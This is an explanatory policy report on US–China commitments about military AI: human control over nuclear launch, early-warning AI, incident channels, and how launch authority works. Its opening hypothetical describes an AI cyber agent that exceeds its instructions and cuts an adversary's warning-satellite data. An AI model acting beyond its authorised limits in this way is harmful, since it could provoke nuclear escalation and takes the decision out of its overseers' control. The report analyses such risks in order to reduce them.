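# US–China Guardrails on Military AI: Nuclear Launch, Early Warning and Incident Hotlines

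## What a minimal floor for military AI is meant to prevent

The United States and China both use artificial intelligence in their armed forces, and each is trying to get or stay ahead of the other. They have begun to agree on a few rules to keep that competition from causing a disaster neither wants. The first came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rules deal mostly with moments when a mistake could lead to war, and none of them limits how capable either country's AI may become.

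In one such moment, an AI system that one military uses for cyber operations might get into the other country's nuclear command system (the people, sensors, computers and links that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders) and cut off data from some of the warning satellites. The AI system may have malfunctioned or gone beyond its instructions, or an outsider may have taken it over. The officers who lose the data would not know why. They would know only that part of their warning was missing, which is also what they would expect to see just before a real attack.

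The case is hypothetical, but it closely resembles one that worries experts in both countries. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning that such an event could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The article covers proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both have taken part in a Track II dialogue (talks between experts outside government whose results reach officials) that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

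A cyber intrusion may leave a president only minutes to decide because missiles might follow it. Missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service, and missiles from submarines near the coast might need half that. After subtracting the time needed to detect the attack and pass on the order, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes. A president who waits longer may learn that the alarm was false, but may also lose weapons or, worse, the means of commanding them. That is why an apparent attack on the command system is so dangerous. Most of the American system also serves conventional forces (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*), so an operation against ordinary military communications could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

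Some analysts think this scenario is too pessimistic. They argue that the president can choose to wait and that advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. Missile submarines might well survive a first strike and could retaliate later. If these analysts are right, the intrusion would most likely lead to a few tense hours and a diplomatic protest. But the United States received false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War, and it is worth some effort to reduce even a small chance that leaders misjudge the next one.

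### From sensor to launch order

The example here is the American path from first signal to launch, because it is better known than the Chinese one. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in it. To examine where AI might matter, the path can be simplified to five stages: detection, assessment, advice, decision and transmission.

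Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missile. Software searches the data for signs of a launch and raises an alert when a reading passes a preset threshold. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop broadly agreed that militaries had already brought AI into parts of nuclear command, mainly early warning and signals processing (FAS, 2025).

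Assessment means finding out whether the alert is real. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the American practice is to use two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. A fault in one kind of sensor should therefore not be enough to produce a credible warning. Officers at the command centers compare the sources and can look for others. NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, now uses a tool called Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture, where operators previously had to work with separate systems.

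If the warning holds up, the president confers at once with the defense secretary and the country's most senior officers, who explain what seems to be coming and what the options are. They use decision-support software, which filters information or recommends options to a person who then decides. It already calculates where each missile is heading and when it will arrive, and it can model the consequences of different responses. In their primer, Saltini and colleagues suggest that AI will go further by generating new strike options and reordering existing ones as intelligence changes.

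The US president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule him, though commanders may question an order's legality and try to change it. The president picks one of the prepared plans, or asks for another if there is time, and proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. There is no public evidence that AI is used in this decision, and American policy rules it out. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the US promised to keep a human involved in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", and informing a decision includes providing warning and advice.

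Once a human has decided to use nuclear weapons, the order has to reach the forces that will carry it out. Pre-programmed software can compose the authenticated message. Very-low-frequency transmitters reach submerged submarines, and relay aircraft can take over if an attack destroys ground stations. AI might help route the message through a damaged network. Air Force and Space Force officers favor this use in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, but they insist that a machine alone will never decide to use the weapons.

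The people who run the system call their core requirement "always/never". The system must always carry out a president's order, whatever the conditions, and must never permit a launch without one or by accident. Cortino and Murphy describe these aims as being in tension, and AI makes that tension easier to see. A tool that transmits orders faster helps with "always", but it helps with "never" only if it also makes false alarms and false orders less likely, which depends a good deal on the kind of tool.

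### Fixed rules, learned patterns and language models

Much of what people call AI in nuclear command is decades-old automation that follows rules written in advance, so the same input always gives the same output. One example is an alert that goes off when a heat reading passes a certain value. Engineers can read and test the rule, but it can still be a bad one, because the alert will go off for anything that meets its conditions, including things nobody thought of. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) notes that planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they could follow and verify.

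In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to a large set of examples until it can sort new ones correctly, without anyone writing the rule. Deep learning is a variant that does this through many layers of calculation. Such programs can recognize a mobile missile launcher in a satellite image or detect that a piece of equipment is about to fail. They work well when new cases resemble the old ones. But no country has ever recorded a real nuclear missile attack, the case that matters most, so developers have to rely on missile tests, simulations and data on ordinary launches.

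Language models are machine-learning systems that learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text. A commander could use one to summarize intelligence reports or draft a list of options. With access to other software, a language model can also work as an agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of steps toward a goal. The intruder in the opening case could be an agent of this kind. A language model's mistakes pose a different problem from a failed sensor's, because a wrong summary can read as well as a right one.

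Mishra and Reiner describe the AI in nuclear command so far as narrow, meaning that each tool does one sort of task. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI has begun, and they cite the work of OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons establishment. That work is thin evidence, because a laboratory that tests a language model on nuclear research questions has not connected it to a warning system. But AI can matter even outside the nuclear command system. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* draws attention to image recognition and language models in ordinary intelligence work, which can give leaders false confidence about a situation before any missile warning arrives.

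Public knowledge of all this is patchy, especially for China. Chinese official sources leave so much unclear that SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, also had to rely on technical journals, media and industry reports to compare China, India and the United States. China has a simpler command system with less Cold War hardware to replace, which makes it easier to add new technology. It is also developing early warning that would allow launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, this gives Beijing a stronger reason to use AI on warning data. Launch on warning would also put Chinese leaders under the kind of time pressure that American presidents have faced for decades.

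### Guardrails, floors and arms control

A guardrail here is a single rule or communication channel meant to keep competition from causing a disaster neither side wants. A floor is the minimal set of guardrails that two rivals keep while they compete on everything else. Both terms come from American policy. Zhao (2023), in *US actions push 'guardrails' off track*, traces the idea of a floor under the relationship to Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, and reports that Beijing found it increasingly untenable as American politicians pressed for a harder line. Global Times' *US can't unilaterally define 'guardrails' of ties with China* (2021), an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, had already agreed that competition should not turn into conflict, but objected to the United States deciding alone what the guardrails should be.

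None of this is arms control, which means agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with a way to check compliance. New START, for example, capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting forces. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), such measures generally work through transparency, notification and monitoring. They are quicker to arrange than treaties and easier to adapt, but UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, cautions that they cannot replace binding agreements.

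Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, firmly classifies the AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 as confidence-building measures. They do not restrain either country's AI development or alter the balance of power, and they have no verification or enforcement. The promise of human control over nuclear launch is harder to classify. It restricts how a government may use its weapons, as arms control does, but it is a sentence in two governments' meeting summaries, with no inspections to verify it.

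### Why rivals might accept a floor

Neither government currently wants to limit its AI. President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the commanding heights of science and technology. A cap on capabilities would reward whichever side cheated. China also suspects that talk of AI safety may be a pretext for denying it technology.

Accidental war is a different problem because it also harms the side that causes it. Neither Washington nor Beijing would want its own software to set off a nuclear exchange, even if the other had promised nothing, so each would gain little by cheating on a rule against such an accident. Chinese officials have described the danger in much the same terms as American ones. China's ambassador for disarmament told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation, and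 that weapons should remain under human control.

After Trump met Xi in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead over China, but that a human role in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same week, his government moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips.

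The separation is not quite as clean as Bessent suggests. Human review takes time, and a commander may value that time more than the protection review provides. A government may want to keep the option of using AI to disable its rival's command system in a war. Reporting a malfunction reveals something about the system. A floor is easy to accept where it forbids only what nobody wants to do, and harder to accept as it restricts more of what governments want to do.

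The floor under discussion has four parts, some agreed and some only proposed. First, only a person could decide to use nuclear weapons. Second, the two sides would govern how early-warning systems use AI to detect and judge an attack, so that it gives leaders more time to decide, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington has urged. Third, no AI would start a major military operation by itself, and under Sisson's proposal only humans could initiate an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system. Fourth, incident channels would let one government tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation before the other treated it as deliberate.

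The launch rule would help little in the opening case, where humans control the weapons throughout and the danger is that they will misunderstand what has happened to their satellites. A rule on autonomous cyberattacks might have prevented the intrusion, if the intruding system obeyed its orders, and a working hotline might have helped after the intrusion began.

The launch rule was also the easiest to agree on. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that Biden and Xi agreed not to let AI decide on a nuclear launch because neither would ever have considered it. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, also regards an algorithm that launches on its own as relatively easy for governments to disavow, and sees the risk in how military organizations adopt AI. Both may be right about launch, but rules on warning, cyberattacks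 or hotlines could require governments to give something up. The test for each part of the floor is therefore whether it would lead either government to build, order or tell its rival something that it would not have without the rule.

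## What Washington and Beijing have agreed since 2023

Most of what the two governments have agreed on AI exists only in officials' remarks to reporters and in readouts, the summaries each government publishes after a diplomatic meeting. Each side chooses what to include in its own readout, so a commitment is best established when both have published it in similar words. Both did so for the nuclear promise of November 2024 and the incident channel of September 2026. The only source for the newest rule, that AI should not start major military action on its own, is one American official.

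### Woodside and Geneva, 2023–2024

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. They agreed to set up government talks on artificial intelligence, according to *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a bulletin from Xinhua, China's state news agency. In a briefing transcribed by the White House, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, later described the task as working together on "AI safety and risk". He said the two governments had not yet reached an agreement on nuclear weapons.

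The talks, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, were the first formal meeting on AI between the two governments. They ended without a joint statement, a shared project or a new rule, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a later newsletter article. The American side called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese side called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, such as export controls on chips.

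The two governments sent different kinds of officials. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. China's delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, with the agencies that usually negotiate on AI in a supporting role. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to stabilize the overall relationship, as it had used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing AI risks. If so, Beijing could consider the meeting a success merely because it took place, but Washington needed a second meeting and preferably a result.

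The two governments also disagreed about who should write international rules. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role. The United States did not endorse that and preferred to talk about building "global consensus" rather than about rules or standards.

The governments agreed to a second round but did not hold it. In September 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University, still counted Geneva as the last official AI dialogue in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). She found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had let more than two years pass without another.

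### Lima: one sentence on nuclear weapons

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this commitment in their readouts, so neither can easily claim that the other invented it. The White House readout also included an even vaguer statement that the two leaders wanted their countries to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

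The nuclear sentence does not mention AI. The connection comes from the surrounding discussion and from Sullivan, who told reporters that the statement concerned "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine". The verb "maintain" implies that humans already have control and that neither military needs to change anything. The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it. It is a political statement, and the two leaders did not define human control or set a penalty for breaking the promise.

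Only part of the timeline for negotiating this one sentence is public. In Lima, a reporter suggested that the two sides must have settled it beforehand and asked whether China had changed its position. Sullivan replied that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside" and did not elaborate. The two sides therefore reached the agreement at some point in the year between the summits, though they may have started negotiating earlier.

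China seems to have changed its position. Another reporter pointed out that Beijing had recently refused to join a declaration from a conference in Seoul that, by the reporter's summary, ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese side. Beijing may have disliked other parts of the declaration, or may have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington and get some diplomatic credit for it.

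Sullivan acknowledged that the sentence would do little at first. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He thought it made sense to begin with a "straightforward proposition" and build on it. He called this nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control.

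On this account, the promise was valuable mainly as a first step, so its value depends largely on whether another followed. Sullivan declined to predict one and said it would be partly up to China. When a reporter asked whether the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward, he said that Biden's team had received "no assurances of any kind".

### Beijing, May 2026: the talks resume on a different subject

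The new administration at first showed little interest in restarting the AI talks, though many people had expected it to, and according to Geopolitechs, chip exports and computing power got most of the attention in the relationship. That changed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

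The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then. Trump came close to confirming it on Fox News but was ambivalent about its purpose. He said it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails to a competitor and that "it does not really work that way too much", then added that "we want to have some guardrails".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors. He had just described a sudden jump in the ability of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months.

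This problem differs from the one discussed in Lima because a criminal group with a stolen model threatens both governments, and they can cooperate against it without discussing their own forces. Neither Guo's announcement nor Bessent's remarks addressed nuclear weapons or what the two militaries might do to each other.

### Washington, September 2026: a dialogue and a channel

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' economic talks, prepared the next step in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussions as part of "consultations on economic and trade issues". Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that the officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of potential threats. Bessent focused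 on creating a channel for incidents, according to Berkowitz's Axios report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

On 24 September, during Xi's visit, President Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He said China took the same position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026).

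A day later the White House published a fact sheet with two commitments on AI, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the AI passages of both. Trump had recently begun to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the American text uses that term.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
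| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

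The texts are so similar that the two governments almost certainly negotiated them together. Both refer to a "next" exchange, which suggests that the governments count the September talks as the first. Both also describe the channel as one the two sides have agreed to set up, not one that already works.

The only visible disagreement is over what to call the technology. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout its passage on the talks. When reporters asked about the new term, China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The word itself matters little, but the White House announced an agreement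 that China's own document does not confirm, which is a reason for caution when the only source for an agreement is American.

The published commitments also promise less than what the officials had discussed in New York. They provide for an exchange of views on risks, which is less than a promise to share information about them, and neither text requires either government to warn the other of anything. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to report.

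The dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, so they are easily compatible with Trump's wish to leave AI where it was. Xi took a more cautious tone during the visit and said that the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The AI passages of the two texts contain no such statement, and they also omit the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons.

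The summit's most directly military result was a separate agreement to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between the two armed forces. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found China's one-page statement on the memorandum light on detail. Neither AI text links the AI incident channel to this military work. Economic officials negotiated that channel, so it is unclear whether it will reach the officers who would need it in a crisis.

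### Shenzhen, November 2026: a rule from one side

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne carries the Reuters report of the interview, in which he put the rule in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
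- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are three different rules. The first applies to every military decision an AI makes, however small. The second allows an AI to act alone as long as the action is not a major one. The third applies to major operations whether or not they use AI, and requires a person to be involved only at the launch. All three are broader than the Lima promise in that they go beyond nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke mostly of people being "involved", which is a weaker requirement than Lima's "human control". He was speaking in a television interview, so his wording was probably not carefully drafted, and he may have been paraphrasing a single sentence from memory.

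The Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its website on the day of the meeting. In its only sentence on AI, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions or major operations, and it presents the AI sentence as Xi's own view of what the two countries should do. By contrast, it says elsewhere that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

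China has neither confirmed nor contradicted Bessent's description of the rule. A general principle that AI should stay under human control would presumably cover a military attack, and Chinese officials had called for human control of weapons earlier in the year. Xi may have agreed to a specific rule that his government chose not to publish. Or he may have repeated his general principle, as he had in Washington, and the Americans may have taken this as agreement to something narrower. The second explanation fits the Chinese text better, but there is not enough public evidence to confirm it.

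Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that day reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no date (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Even this was a small step forward for China, which has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than the other two countries'. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the reaffirmation but wanted "much more than rhetoric".

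*Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), a scathing Newsweek summary of the three leaders' declaration, lists nuclear war, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the reach of international courts among its subjects, but not AI. A rule on military AI would have fitted easily beside the sentence on nuclear war, and all three leaders would have put their names to it. Perhaps nobody proposed one, or perhaps the Russians would not accept it.

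More than a week later, on 28 November, neither government had explained how the rule would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is also unclear whether the dialogue that both had promised for November took place, because the Chinese readout from Shenzhen mentions neither a session nor any progress on the incident channel. The presidents did discuss AI that month, and the two governments could conceivably count that conversation as the promised dialogue.

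Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce were left for that meeting. The summit would be an obvious occasion to publish a joint text on military AI, if the two governments have one.

### The record so far

| Date | Commitment | Who stated it | Binding? | Next step promised, and what came of it |
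|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023, Woodside | Hold government talks on AI | Both governments | No | First session; held in Geneva six months later |
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | None beyond continued contact | Each government separately | No | A second round, agreed later; had not taken place by early September 2026 |
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in their readouts | No | None |
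| May 2026, Beijing | Open a government dialogue on AI | China's foreign ministry; Trump and Bessent informally | No | The dialogue; both governments announced it in September |
| 25–26 September 2026, Washington | AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in nearly identical texts | No | An exchange in November and a working channel; neither confirmed |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | No major military action by AI alone | Bessent only; Xi spoke of human control in general | No | None announced |

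## Human control over the decision to launch

Unlike the American text of the Lima promise, the Chinese text mentions AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, quotes the Chinese version as "human control, instead of AI". Both texts require a person to decide, but neither specifies which person, how long before the launch, or on what information.

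### The American launch procedure

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), written for the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructs the procedure partly from interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. When satellites detect a launch that seems to be heading for the United States, duty teams tell their commanders how confident they are that it is an attack. Officers then open an emergency conference and add increasingly senior officials, up to the president if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably connect the president at once.

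If the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the duty officer at the Pentagon's command center convenes a formal nuclear decision conference. A military aide, always nearby, carries the "football", a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared strikes. President Carter found the original book too dense for a quick decision, and a later aide compared the simplified list of options to a "Denny's breakfast menu". If none of the options suits the president, planners can prepare a small strike fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds of weapons. Lawyers review even a hurried plan.

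The president's code only proves his identity. Once officers have checked it, the command center turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the separate codes that unlock the weapons. This could take as little as a minute.

The crews open their safes and compare the codes in the message with those on a sealed card. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people. On land, five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. A launch needs votes from only two crews, so the other three could refuse without stopping it. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, that land-based missiles would fire two minutes after the order and submarines after fifteen. Blair added that nobody could reverse the order.

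Most people in this chain inform the president or carry out his decision. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command, according to the Congressional Research Service. He would help authenticate an order and make sure the president understood its implications, but he could not veto it. Software could in principle take over any job in the chain, and the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself.

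| Step | Who does it now | What a machine could do instead | Does the Lima sentence forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the conference | Duty officers and commanders | Alert the president automatically | No |
| Present options | Strategic Command, planners and lawyers | Write and rank the options | No |
| Decide | The president | Choose to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Authenticate | Officers at the command center | Check the president's code | Probably not |
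| Send the order | Command center staff | Compose and transmit the message | No, if a person has decided |
| Launch | Missile and submarine crews | Fire on receipt of a valid message | Probably not |

As the last row shows, a government could remove every launch crew and still argue that a human had made the decision. Crews are a weak check on a president because their task is to confirm that an order is genuine, not that it is wise. But they may notice that something is badly wrong, and a faked order would have to fool all of them.

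### What is known of the Chinese procedure

China's political leadership commands the military through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Under what Beijing calls the chairman responsibility system, he alone has the authority to order a nuclear launch, according to AI Frontiers. In the United States, too, the decision formally belongs to one person.

Outsiders do not know how China's leader would prove his identity when ordering a launch, whom he would have to consult, or who could give the order if he were dead. According to China's 2008 defense white paper, the country's nuclear missiles are not aimed at any country in peacetime, go on alert under a nuclear threat, and are used to strike back after a nuclear attack. Analysts have long believed that China keeps most of its warheads separate from its missiles in peacetime, which means that many people would have to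 do physical work before a launch.

Launch on warning requires missiles with their warheads on board and crews ready to fire. If China adopted it, the country would lose much of the protection it now gets from launching slowly, and the Lima promise would matter more.

### Hard cases

The promise plainly forbids a machine that decides to use nuclear weapons and sends the order itself. It is less clear how the promise applies to a system that activates only after the leaders are dead.

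The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in the 1980s, was meant to guarantee retaliation after a strike that killed the leadership. The military would switch it on in a crisis. It would then monitor seismic, light and radiation sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country. The journalist David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that the Soviets also considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The United States had a rocket that could broadcast launch codes if leaders could not, as Cortino and Murphy describe, but people decided when to use it.

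Perimeter probably complies with the Lima sentence because the officers in the bunker make the final decision to launch. But a machine determines when that decision passes to them, and they would know little about the outside world beyond the information it provided.

A fully automatic version ought to fail the test. The natural reading of the promise is that a person must decide after the warning or the attack, with the chance to say no, though neither government has said so. Defenders of an automatic system could argue that the leader had already decided to fire under certain conditions when he switched it on. That argument would leave the promise with almost no meaning, because somebody always switches the machine on.

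Authority delegated in advance is easier to reconcile with the text, which does not say that the human in control must be the president. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. The difficulty arises when software reports that the conditions for using this authority have been met. An officer with standing orders to fire if an attack is confirmed and the president cannot be reached may feel that the computer's report leaves nothing important to decide.

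*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a similar problem for national leaders, using a hypothetical automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a single high-confidence recommendation. The leader is formally in control but has no other information with which to judge the recommendation. The article favors terms such as "meaningful human control", which at least draw attention to what the person is supposed to contribute. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) proposes a more concrete remedy. It would separate early warning from the systems that authorize a launch, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. This would prevent a false alarm from leading directly to a launch order, although the person in between could still believe it.

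Suppose, finally, that a president orders a strike on missile silos, and a few minutes later an AI system learns that the missiles have moved to a road near a city and changes the target to that road. A human decided to use nuclear weapons, as Lima requires, but no human chose the new target. There would be little time to make such a change for missiles and much more for bombers, which need hours to reach their targets. If the decision to use a weapon includes the choice of target, the change violates the promise. It also skips the legal review that even a hurried plan now gets. If the president had approved such changes in advance, within limits, the case would be another form of delegation.

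### What each country requires of itself

The broadest American rule is still in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which calls for a human "in the loop" for warning and advice as well as for the launch itself. It also covers decisions to "terminate" the use of nuclear weapons, so a machine should not be able to keep a nuclear war going either. But the review is a policy document, and another administration can replace it.

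Congress has passed a narrower provision, Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checking messages from commanders and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This protects the steps after the president's decision, including the work of the launch crews, which the Lima statement leaves out. The section does not require the president to make the decision himself, presumably because Congress took that for granted. It also does not ban any particular system or set a penalty.

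Drafts of these rules have twice covered the advice a president relies on, only for the final versions to leave it out. In July 2024 Senator Edward Markey proposed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), that would have written the posture review's language on "informing and executing" into law. The enacted section mentions only execution. A similar change had already occurred in diplomacy. John Shanahan, a retired general who writes for the Arms Control Association, notes that an early draft of the American declaration on responsible military AI called for human involvement in both informing and executing nuclear decisions. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons. A government can keep a promise that its leader will make the decision without changing much else, but a promise about everything that informs the leader would also affect intelligence work, planning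 and a great deal of ordinary software.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a stricter rule in 2026. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). This would put something close to the Lima promise into law. The draft omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier, so it would not settle the case of the moved missiles.

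The ban's future was uncertain. The House committee's text was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon. The full House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The same month, the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up its own bill, which was not enough to begin debate (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). To become law, the ban has to survive negotiations between the two chambers.

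China's main domestic constraint is its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. It has made this pledge since its first nuclear test in 1964 and repeated it in its arms control white paper of November 2025. The United States has never made such a pledge, and its president may legally order a first strike. No-first-use does not cover who or what makes the decision to launch, but it reduces the need for haste, because a country that waits until it has been hit has less use for a machine that reacts in seconds.

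Launch on warning also weakens that protection. Beijing could argue that launching at the first reliable sign of incoming missiles is still retaliation, because the other side has already attacked. But if the sign is false, China will have used nuclear weapons first while believing it was keeping its no-first-use promise. The policy would then depend on the accuracy of China's sensors and on the judgment of people who had only a few minutes to question the warning.

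### Does the promise cost anything?

An AI Frontiers article argues that Biden and Xi gave up nothing by promising to keep the launch decision under human control. It says political leaders are confident in their own judgment and would not hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine, and that authoritarian leaders would be even less willing than elected ones. It also argues that militaries have little need for AI in this role, because AI helps most with fast campaigns against many moving targets, while nuclear plans mostly concern large targets that planners chose long ago. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

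*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) finds that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning and office work in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. In 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear power intended to put AI directly into its command system or formal decision procedures.

This is good evidence about the present, but weaker evidence about how a government would act if it thought it could lose its leaders and missiles in a single attack. The Soviet leadership was authoritarian and jealous of its power, and it still approved Perimeter. Fear of decapitation can push a ruler toward automation because he dislikes sharing authority. Letting generals launch without him would require trusting them, and a machine that acts only after his death may seem less risky.

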